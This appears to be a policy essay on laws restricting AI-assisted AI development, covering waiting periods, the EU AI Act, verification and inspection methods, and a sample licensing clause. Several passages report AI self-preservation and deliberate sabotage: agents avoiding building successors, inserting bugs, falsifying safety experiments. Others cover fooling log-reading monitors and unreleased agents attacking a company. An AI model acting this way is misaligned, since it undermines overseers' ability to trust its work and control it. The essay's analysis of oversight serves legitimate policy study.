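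Representative Ro Khanna of California announced the Human Control Over AI Act in a summary given to CNBC. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves until safeguards exist and a new federal agency approves the activity. This is in effect a licensing rule that begins with a ban. If "recursively self-improve" is read strictly, the ban would affect no current system, but if it is read loosely, the ban would cover Anthropic's use of Claude to build the next Claude. A narrow optimiser would probably be lawful under either reading, because it improves something other than itself.

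Khanna's bill deals with approval better than the red lines do. The agency would license model training, and independent auditors inside every leading AI company would report directly to the agency. The auditors could see whether a company's approvers understood what they were signing. Employees who disabled logging would face criminal penalties, which would help preserve a record of what the AI had done. The agency would concentrate on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, so it might miss a small laboratory that found a much cheaper training method.

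A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would start by collecting information and would not ban anything. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, track how well AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask companies how much work their AI completes without human review. This monitoring would supply some of the measurements needed to set a threshold for autonomous research.

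The public calls give less detail about tools. In the Future of Life Institute's statement, Brakel asks countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done", as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. Brakel also opposes shielding AI companies from liability and wants governments to invest in hardware that could verify an agreement between the United States and China. The statement doesn't cover which uses should stop or who would judge whether the research was complete.

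In October 2025, Bengio and Hinton joined a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), the prohibition should last until scientists broadly agree that developers can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports the work. Like the three-property rule, the proposal bans a result and doesn't mention the tools people use to reach it.

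### Internal use under the EU AI Act

A developer can use a model for capability work long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), it is an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers such use.

The Act applies to companies that place AI on the EU market or put it into service there, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use". That supports applying the Act to a European developer's internal tools. For an American developer whose staff use a model only in California, the argument for applying the Act has to rely on another provision, which covers systems whose output is used in the Union. A regulator might argue that a model sold in Europe is partly the output of the internal system that helped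 build it, but that argument is weak.

Two exemptions, however, might exclude models that a company uses only internally. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A coding agent the company also sells would not qualify, but a model it built only for its own researchers might, if commercial work on AI capabilities counts as scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. A company could argue that an unreleased model is still in development even if its staff use it every day.

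A possible further distinction appears in a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. The duties for general-purpose models should not apply to a developer's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service" to others and doesn't affect people's rights. That description fitted AI that wrote a few scripts for its developer, but it fits less well now that Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which is developing the next Claude as its product.

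Even if the Act applies, it doesn't ban the use of AI to build AI. It requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risk. California's SB 53 is more direct, since it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models. Under both laws, a company can keep using AI to build AI if it manages the risk.

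### Arguments against a ban

The main political objection is that a ban would slow American developers while Chinese ones continued. In September Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." An executive order from his administration rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models.

The objection has some force against the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, because the pause would bind American companies at once, while the international agreements that the bill calls for would take years and might never be reached. The bill also calls for export controls, which have so far delayed Chinese chip-making without stopping it. The objection is weaker against the permanent ban, because being first to build a system that nobody can control would be little advantage.

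Other critics think these bans are worded too broadly. One commenter on the Global Call pointed out that evolutionary algorithms, an old and harmless kind of search program, contain entities that copy themselves. Another participant replied that such programs stay on one machine and anyone can switch them off. The distinction is sensible, but a legislature would have to write it into the law because the example in the Global Call doesn't include it.

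Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions whether AI systems would choose to improve themselves. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a more capable AI would threaten the system that built it for the same reasons it would threaten people. He imagines an AI that makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The new system might take apart the hardware the old one runs on. Giving the new system the same goal might not help, because the two would compete for metal if each got credit only for the clips it made itself.

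(Salib writes of AI systems fearing and wanting things, but says that readers can take these words as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.)

Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI systems gain three abilities: improving themselves, recognising this danger, and giving an improved version safe goals. A system that can improve itself and see the danger, but can't yet make the improved version's goals safe, has a reason to stay as it is. Salib thinks such systems are likely, because roughly human-level intelligence is enough to see the danger, while people still find it hard to give AI safe goals. He adds that AI systems may be better than people at cooperating to avoid an arms race. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

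Salib doesn't oppose regulation, but he warns that rules aimed at an unlikely danger could draw attention away from more likely ones. His warning is a reason to give less priority to bans on AI that improves itself on its own initiative. The warning has little bearing on permitted tools, because people decide to use them. A narrow optimiser has no goals that its successor could threaten, and coding agents already do capability work when engineers ask them to.

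If Salib is right that more capable agents could have a reason to avoid building their successors, they might do the job badly on purpose when people ordered them to. Clymer and colleagues describe similar sabotage by agents with goals their developers didn't intend. Such agents could, for example, insert bugs into code or falsify the results of safety experiments. An approver who only read the agent's summary would be unlikely to notice the sabotage.

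## Waiting periods before a model may work on its successor

A ban on AI that improves AI has to define how much human involvement makes the improvement acceptable. A waiting period avoids that question by letting a new model work on its successors after a fixed number of days, regardless of how much people supervise the work.

Anthropic's chief executive called for a waiting period on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It would serve as a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, one of five elements in the federal legislation he outlines. The other four are risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators embedded in AI companies, and pacing of the frontier in general.

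### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's own rule

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. One end is work that AI companies have done for years, such as using models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code that filters training data. The other end is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, which he thinks no company should attempt.

Amodei proposes a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor, in a passage quoted at length in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). For an initial 60 to 90 days, nobody could use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which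 slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would also give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

The rule applies only to new frontier models, so companies could keep using older models and narrow optimisers as before. It also restricts only a new model's work on its successor. Under Amodei's wording, a company could give the new model to its lawyers and accountants on the first day.

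Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the recommended 60 to 90 days, before any of its newly trained models that advance the frontier may do research on future models. Safety work is exempt, and Amodei says the company may lengthen the period. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* links the shorter wait to pressure from investors, who had bought shares in Anthropic's stock-market debut earlier that month.

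Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

### When the clock starts

A waiting period needs a starting date, but a model has no obvious one. Developers save many copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and often keep adjusting it after staff start using it.

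Earlier in November, the LessWrong user annawang (2026) proposed in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* that the waiting period start when the developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights. The auditor can therefore confirm later that the model in use is the one on file, without holding a copy that someone might steal.

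During the wait, the developer may keep training the checkpoint but may otherwise use it only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems take longer to find in more capable models, such as problems that appear only when many agents work together or when one agent works for a long time. The post argues against blocking further training too, because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and because their methods would keep improving while training was paused, so the next run would produce a bigger jump.

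Under the proposal, a family of models has to wait once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. If each model were compared only with the one before it, a developer could call each of ten successive 5% gains insignificant, even though they compound to 63%. The proposal prevents this by keeping the same point of comparison until another model completes its wait. Developers who wrongly claim that a model isn't covered would face a penalty, and harmless models would be exempt because they fall below a minimum level of ability.

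In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that is already causing damage. The body that sets the standards would then confirm or revoke the decision.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, has suggested a much longer wait. As quoted by annawang, its proposal lets AI systems conduct or assist AI research only if they "were trained at least 9 months ago".

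OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In October, a two-month waiting period would have limited researchers to agents from August, which would have had a success rate of about 38% if the rate grew by the same percentage each month. A nine-month period would have limited them to agents from January, which presumably did no better than the 23% of March.

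### What one wait costs

During a waiting period, researchers keep working with the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed the new one would have given it.

Suppose the new model makes research 1.25 times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, researchers do what would have taken 48 days with the new one. The wait has cost them 12 days. For a wait of *d* days and a model that speeds up research by a factor of *g*, the loss is

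*d* × (1 − 1/*g*)

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days lost | 5.5 days lost | 8.2 days lost |
| 1.25 times | 2.8 | 12 | 18 |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 | 20 | 30 |
| Twice | 7 | 30 | 45 |

Nobody has published a good estimate of *g* for a single new model. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, but that speedup came from several generations of models and from causes other than AI, so *g* for one model must be well under two.

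OpenAI's staff survey provides a rough check. Researchers were asked what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, the loss of computing power would slow research to about 85% of its speed, and the loss of staff to about 76%. A company that went without the agents for 90 days would therefore lose 13 to 22 days of progress. A 90-day wait for one new model should delay it by no more than that, since the company keeps its existing agents. The survey asked about teams and the rule of thumb is for companies, so these figures indicate only the order of magnitude.

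### How 60 days become 126

Published estimates of the total delay are much longer than 12 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how automated research might lead to superintelligence (ASI). In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They assume that research continues during the wait with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

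The total delay can exceed the waiting period because every generation has to wait. If each new model is 1.25 times as fast as the one before, a 60-day wait loses 12 days per generation, or 120 days over ten generations. The loss also grows if new models arrive more often than every 60 days, because the newest model a company may use is then at least two generations behind. Working for 60 days with a model two generations behind loses about 22 days.

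Lifland gives estimates for two earlier milestones, from his group's own modelling.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | Lifland |
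| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume the rule begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption. A law that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities would achieve less. His figures are also medians of very wide distributions. The two sets of estimates are consistent, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same group's modelling.

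That modelling also assumes that AI will greatly speed up research. If progress levels off early, as one camp at CSET's workshop expected, each new model would speed up research only slightly, so a waiting period would cause little delay, though there would also be less reason to want a delay.

Anthropic's pause in pretraining looks less effective by this measure. Lifland's group estimates that pausing pretraining for six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The 14-day wait sounds more modest, but it causes a longer delay as long as Anthropic applies it to every new model from now on.

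### Who decides what is safety work

Anthropic's rule lets staff use the new model for safety work from the first day, so whether a use is allowed depends only on the kind of work. A researcher might ask the model to build a better grader for other models' answers. If the grader catches dishonest answers, building it is safety work. But the company can also train its next model to score well with the grader, which may make that model more capable at everything the grader measures.

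Under a voluntary rule, the company ultimately classifies such jobs. Companies keep records that could help. OpenAI counts the workweeks its researchers spend in each research area. Those documented for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, through new hires and researchers who moved over from other work. No rule at OpenAI gave safety teams earlier access to a new model in those months, so nobody had that reason to inflate the count. Once labeling work "safety" gives staff access to the best model, managers will be tempted to use the label generously. An auditor who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether effort had shifted or only the labels had changed, and would have to read a sample of the requests staff sent to the model.

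A legislature could decide whether to allow a job based on where its results go. During the wait, staff could use the new model for any safety research, but nothing it produced could enter the training of a frontier model. For example, a researcher could build and study a grader, but could not yet use that grader to train a frontier model. Where results go is easier to check than a researcher's motive, though ideas a researcher remembers are harder to hold back than code.

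Dropping the exemption altogether would be simpler, but it would delay safety and capability research equally, and safety research would lose the head start it gets with every new model. The size of that head start depends on how much the new model speeds up safety work. If the factor is 1.25, safety researchers with access do as much in a 60-day wait as they would have done in 75 days without the model, while capability researchers do 60 days' worth, so the head start is 15 days' worth of work. But Chan and colleagues argue that safety work may be harder to speed up. If the factor is only 1.05, the head start shrinks to three days.

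The exemption is also risky because it lets a model that nobody has finished testing work on the methods people will use to test and control it. An agent with goals its developers didn't intend could do more damage by falsifying a safety experiment than by writing a slow kernel. The rule annawang proposes avoids most of this danger because, read literally, it lets people test the new model but not use it for safety research. Safety research would then have to use the older model too. A law could instead allow only testing for the first few weeks and supervised safety research after that.

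### Is the wait too short?

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying in September that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it "bought us even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A delay of 126 days is about a third of the shorter period. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide the time he wants.

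In their results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about two days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a six-month wait would delay it by about a year, and the nine-month rule by about a year and a half. This extrapolation deserves little weight, but it suggests that the main weakness of Amodei's proposal is the number of days he chose, which he would let an agency increase.

He could also reply that the wait is one of five elements and is partly meant to allow study. A 60-day wait may set the company back by only 12 days of progress, yet it gives evaluators 60 days with a model before the model can affect its successor. The wait therefore provides time for testing with little delay to the company, but it is a poor way to get time to solve alignment if that takes years.

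Lifland believes it does. He supports a waiting period but wants a longer one. He also prefers capping the computing power companies use for AI research to Amodei's idea of blocking models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capabilities. His first choice is to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks companies can do this. The right length for a waiting period depends heavily on whether they can. A few extra months of testing are valuable if careful engineering is enough to make AI safe, but four months will hardly matter if researchers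 still lack the basic methods.

### Checking the dates

In a September essay, Amodei used the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* replied that nobody can count a rate of self-improvement the way satellites could count missiles. From outside, a data centre training a model's successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The article also notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance.

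The article appeared before Amodei proposed a waiting period. A waiting period is easier to verify than the rate of research, because an inspector only needs to know when a model was ready and when staff first used it to improve another. The company's servers can record both dates.

A hash proves that a checkpoint existed by the day the developer filed it, but doesn't prove that nobody used it before then or during the wait. It also can't reveal a checkpoint that the developer never filed. AI companies have internal models more powerful than any they have released, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out in a post quoted by thezvi. An auditor would therefore need inside access to a complete list of the models running on a company's chips and logs of what they were doing.

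Embedded evaluators could provide that access, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them on nearly the same terms as employees. According to thezvi, the companies are not fully keeping the promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that written reports would constrain a company determined to game them, and notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy. So inspectors could in principle verify a waiting period at companies that let them read server logs, but could hardly verify one elsewhere, including in China.

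### Does it protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, accuses Amodei of helping incumbents. According to Freedom Bunker, Le Pogam argues that regulating frontier laboratories that have large legal teams lets them write the rules and shut everyone else out. The New Indian Express makes a related point, citing economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

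The charge fits some of Amodei's programme better than the waiting period. Audits and risk assessments cost money, which a large company can spare more easily. A waiting period slows only companies with a model at the frontier. A company that is catching up could put its new model to work at once, as long as the model was no better than the leader's. Amodei also opposes letting a federal law override stricter state laws, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply. A company seeking protection would more likely ask for the opposite on both points.

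Anthropic's voluntary rule doesn't favour Anthropic, because Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and has announced no such wait. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a good policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. A voluntary wait does, which is a reason to make it compulsory for every frontier company.

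Le Pogam makes a stronger point when he asks who controls the regulator. An agency that can lengthen the wait "substantially" can delay one company's model while letting a rival's proceed, and Fist and colleagues warn against creating powers that someone could misuse to concentrate AI in a few companies. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by capping the length of extensions, requiring the agency to publish its reasons, and applying any extension to all frontier models.

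### The lead over China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, so a four-month delay could use up much of it.

That comparison assumes that Chinese companies would keep their present pace, but that pace depends partly on having American models to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work, so they would have less to copy if the American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

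In ChinaTalk's view, delaying public release would do less harm to the lead and might even widen the underlying gap, because Chinese companies would get new models to learn from later. Amodei's waiting period restricts research use but doesn't by itself delay release, so a Chinese company could start learning from a new American model before the company that built it could use it for research. Holding back the release for the same 60 to 90 days would prevent that, but customers would have to wait too.

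## Five AI tools tested against each kind of rule

A waiting period restricts the newest general models and leaves narrow optimisers alone, while a control list works best on narrow optimisers. To compare the rules fairly, it helps to try all of them on the same tools. The five tools here are imaginary, but each resembles something companies already use or are trying to build:

- A chip-layout optimiser, which a design-software company sells to chip designers. Like AlphaChip, it arranges the parts of a chip and does nothing else.
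- A training-code optimiser, which a laboratory built for its own use. It searches for versions of training code that run faster or need fewer operations.
- A coding assistant, a general language model that millions of customers use on its developer's servers. It writes code on request, and a person accepts or rejects each change. The developer's own staff use it too.
- A training-data model, which writes practice tasks for other models and grades their answers.
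- An automated safety researcher, which thinks of ways to make AI models safer, writes the experiments and analyses the results. A person approves each experiment. Without that approval it might have all three properties, and the three-property rule would ban it outright.

Each kind of rule has stronger and weaker versions, so the test uses one fixed version of each. The control list requires a licence to sell or use any tool that beats a set score at laying out standard chips or speeding up standard training programs. The purpose test is the clause modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the duty to refuse requires developers to build tools that refuse capability work. The limit on research is Article VIII of MIRI's November 2025 draft. The ban on AI doing the work is ControlAI's ban on using AI systems to improve AI systems. The Beijing red line would allow all five tools, because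 people approve and assist their work. The waiting period is Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

| Rule | Chip-layout optimiser | Training-code optimiser | Coding assistant | Training-data model | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control list | Yes | Yes | Yes, for every customer | No | Probably |
| Purpose test | If the chips are for a banned system | If the code is for a banned system | If the customer is building a banned system | If the data are for a banned system | Rarely |
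| Duty to refuse | Only with an added filter | Only with an added filter | Yes, if it recognises the job | Yes, for nearly all its work | For some experiments |
| Limit on research | For better AI chips | For dramatic savings | If the customer does restricted research | Unclear | If a finding greatly raises capability |
| Ban on AI doing the work | Probably not | Yes | Yes, for work on AI | Yes | Yes, if it improves a model |
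| Waiting period | No | No | New frontier versions only | New frontier versions only | No |

A "yes" means only that the rule applies on paper. Whether anyone would notice a violation is a separate question.

### The hard cases

The training-data model is the easiest of the five to overlook. It grades another model's attempts at practice tasks, and reinforcement learning then favours whatever earned good grades. A laboratory can therefore make its models more capable by improving the tasks without changing its training method, but Article VIII doesn't mention data.

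*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that an agreement could limit how much AI-written data developers use, which models write it, or what subjects it covers. A limit on the amount would be the simplest and probably the weakest, because ten thousand well-graded tasks could teach a model to work alone for hours yet be a tiny part of a training set of trillions of words. A limit on subjects fits the three-property rule better. A regulator could let the tool write grammar exercises freely and require a licence for tasks that reward long stretches of unsupervised work.

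The coding assistant is hard to regulate because the same request can serve almost any purpose. Suppose a customer asks why a training program leaves its graphics processors idle half the time, and the assistant finds that data is loading too slowly and fixes it. A hospital training a program to read scans would need the same fix as a company training a banned agent. The purpose test treats these customers differently, but the assistant may see only the file, and if it asks, the company can claim to be a hospital. The control list removes the need to know the customer's purpose by requiring a licence from everyone, but that would mean millions of licences for a tool that people mostly use to build websites and fix spreadsheets.

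A waiting period doesn't apply to the training-code optimiser, but its application is less clear when an optimiser relies on a frontier model to write its edits, as AlphaEvolve does. The sensible reading is that the new model has to wait and the search program doesn't, so the laboratory would run the search with an older model. This would weaken the search somewhat, since AlphaEvolve found worse solutions with a weaker model.

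ControlAI's ban probably misses the chip-layout optimiser, but this gap is easier to close than the others because someone has to manufacture the chip. Only a few factories make advanced chips, and a designer needs a process design kit, which is a set of files describing what a particular factory can make. Scher suggests that these factories and the design-software companies could work with inspectors, who could also take finished chips apart. A regulator could then leave the optimiser unregulated and control the chips designed with it. But this works only for a rule like Article VIII, which restricts all better AI chips. Under a purpose test, the inspectors would need to know what the eventual buyers planned to do with the chips.

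Lawmakers would regret restricting the automated safety researcher more than any of the other tools. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a test on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had about the same time, five to seven days.

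The same skills are useful for capability work, so a developer could turn the safety researcher into a capability researcher by changing the score it tries to raise. The Institute for Progress considers a rule that would allow reinforcement learning only when its aim is to make a model better aligned, but warns that such a rule "may be impossible to verify in principle". Exempting safety research therefore means having people read what the tool is doing, since no instrument attached to the chips can detect its aim. ControlAI's ban avoids that problem, but it could stop the tool from making a model more honest if a regulator counted that as an improvement.

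### What carries over from weapons law

The Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose and the American test of what a factory can make could both cover AI companies that build their own tools.

AI companies could also borrow a useful practice from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members tell each other when they refuse a sale. Otherwise, a customer who loses access to one coding assistant for working on a banned system can sign up for another the same day. However, competitors who jointly decide whom to serve may break antitrust law. The Institute for Progress wants legal protection for American companies that share information about rivals copying their models' outputs, and lawmakers could extend that protection to warnings about customers.

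Controls that depend on scarcity work poorly for a training-code optimiser, because a laboratory can copy it in seconds. The closest precedent Scher finds for international controls on a category of software is the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 entry on "intrusion software", which is used to break into computers. That precedent is discouraging. Security researchers use similar programs to test defences, and their objections led the US government to abandon its first draft of a rule implementing the entry in 2015. It adopted a narrower rule in 2021.

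A buyer's statement of use is also worth little when a developer is its own customer, because the same managers would write the statement and decide whether to believe it. The regulation of nuclear power is a better model here than the rules on nuclear trade. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher notes, so someone other than the operator watches the daily work.

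AI inspectors would lack the detailed technical standards that reactor inspectors have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, there is still no consensus on which signs of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring or a pause.

### How inspectors could check use

The Institute for Progress wrote its report in response to a July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies who wanted the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The report recommends that officials and companies agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous automated research, but it doesn't call for limits now. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety work, to defences against AI misuse, or to getting existing AI to more users.

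Much of the report is about how to verify compliance with such limits. The Institute for Progress says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use AI chips. Its 23 recommendations include a government and industry consortium to develop the verification technology, prize competitions, and a pilot data centre whose work outsiders could verify.

**Compute records.** The simplest device is a power meter. Training runs thousands of chips in step, which causes large peaks in power use, while running a finished model uses less power, more evenly. A company could disguise one as the other, though probably at some cost. Even without such disguise, a meter couldn't distinguish a coding assistant improving training code from one fixing a shop's website, because both are finished models answering requests.

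Spot checks give more detail. Inspectors rerun a small random sample of a data centre's jobs and compare the results with the company's records. If a share *f* of the jobs is mislabelled and inspectors rerun *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false label is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of jobs are mislabelled, 300 spot checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one job in 10,000 is mislabelled, the chance falls to 3%. Spot checks are therefore likely to expose a large hidden project but unlikely to find the few jobs in which an optimiser discovers a better algorithm.

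Compute records also cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes using the data that enters and leaves a cluster to record evidence of what it did, but leaves the problem of undeclared chips to others. That problem is serious because, according to a finding Scher cites, about half of the new algorithms behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or about 10^21 FLOP. That amount of compute is a millionth of Aguirre's cap on training.

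**Usage logs.** A company that hosts a model can record each request, the model's answer and any programs it runs. Many companies use automatic classifiers to look for forbidden requests. Scher thinks they could add AI development to the forbidden list fairly easily, but would find it much harder to prove to an inspector that the classifier had checked everything. Companies could also cryptographically sign their code records as they create them, so that later changes would be detectable.

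Logs contain trade secrets, so the Institute for Progress suggests letting a trusted AI system read them. The system would report only whether the company had broken the rule, then erase its own memory. The company could try to fool the system with misleading text, as users trick chatbots today. The logs also wouldn't cover a copy of the model on an unrecorded machine.

The Institute for Progress also wants companies to publish figures that logs could supply, such as how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI and how much to those designed by people. It doesn't think the law should require this. Voluntary publication is reasonable for research statistics, but a regulator enforcing a restriction on use would need the figures even from companies that preferred to keep them private.

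**Embedded evaluators.** Evaluators inside a company can ask why a team is building a tool, which is what machine records show least clearly. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to place its own staff in frontier companies, where they would answer to the government instead of the companies.

Some evidence suggests that competing companies will accept this kind of scrutiny. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning the models write before they answer. But evaluators can't follow thousands of agents at once, and they learn nothing about a company that refuses to admit them.

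**Outside audits.** An auditor spends a limited time checking a company's claims against its data. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic is the best example so far. Lorica points out that METR had restricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything from the published report, and whether the findings depended on what was removed. A law should guarantee at least this right, so that readers can tell how much of the evidence they are missing.

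Auditors also need to be independent. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give METR access to their models and let it use them for free. An auditor that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to stay on good terms with it. A legal right of entry would remove that reason. Even then, an audit would describe only the weeks it covered, and the company could change its tools soon afterwards.

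Combining these methods would make it fairly easy to check law-abiding companies, but a small group with its own chips and a downloaded model could avoid all four.

### The case for making AI development a restricted use

A rule on finished systems applies at the last step of development, which permitted tools keep making smaller. The Institute for Progress says training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 100 in three years. Governments that can watch the few data centres with 100,000 advanced chips can't watch every building that could hold 100.

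The discoveries are also permanent, so wrongly allowing them is harder to undo than wrongly restricting them. If a restriction proves unnecessary, the legislature will have lost some years of faster progress but can repeal it. If a necessary restriction is never adopted, the ban on finished systems may become unenforceable.

A law could still reach most of the important work. Leading AI companies now use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve customers, according to the Institute for Progress. Restricting a few of these companies would affect much of the world's AI-assisted capability work, even if small laboratories escaped the restrictions. Scher expects that making frontier research illegal would reduce the effort put into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. His estimate concerns a ban on the research itself, but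 a ban on certain uses of AI would presumably deter investors and employees too.

Some of the danger comes before a system is finished. The OpenAI agents that attacked another company in July were unreleased models in training and internal testing. If agents like these help build their successors, they could weaken the safeguards meant to control the new models. Inspecting only the final system would be too late to prevent this.

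### The case for policing only the finished system

Under the three-property rule, most products of capability work are legal, including better protein models, translation and passive oracles. Making AI development a restricted use burdens all of this work to prevent one outcome that the law already prohibits. The lost benefits could be large, since the Institute for Progress expects more advanced AI to bring faster economic growth and new cures for diseases.

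The acceleration that would justify this drawback is also disputed. METR found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but as of August, independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute adds that even fully automated research might only keep progress at its current rate, because computing power is limited or each further gain takes more effort. In that case, regulators would have time to notice a banned system being developed.

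Enforcement would also be simpler. Inspectors would have to watch the largest training runs and test the resulting models. They wouldn't have to read engineers' requests to a coding assistant or decide whether an experiment was really about safety. The Institute for Progress has recommended a staff of 184 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A staff of that size could plausibly supervise a few dozen training runs, but not the daily work of every AI company. Governments would also have less power to abuse. Scher warns that they could use a system for checking research to suppress legitimate work or political opponents.

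All of this depends on banned systems still needing large training runs. Once a hundred chips are enough, inspectors may have nothing to find until someone uses the system. But the case for restricting use of the tools has a similar weakness. If researchers can discover half of the important algorithms with eight chips, many of the discoveries that a restriction is meant to prevent would happen where regulators aren't looking.

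### A sample clause

A legislature that wanted to restrict AI development could start with something like this:

> 1. A large developer may use an AI system for capability work on a frontier model only with a licence.
> 2. A large developer is anyone who has used more than 10^25 FLOP for AI development in the past 12 months, counting affiliated companies together.
> 3. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10^26 FLOP.
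> 4. Capability work is work that cuts the operations or chip-hours needed to train a frontier model by more than 5%, or raises its score on the regulator's tests by more than 5%. Gains made within 12 months are added together.
> 5. A licence holder must log each use, admit evaluators, and name an engineer who can explain each change before it enters training.

The second paragraph adapts the test for advanced-chip factories, so a hospital or a web designer could use the coding assistant without a licence.

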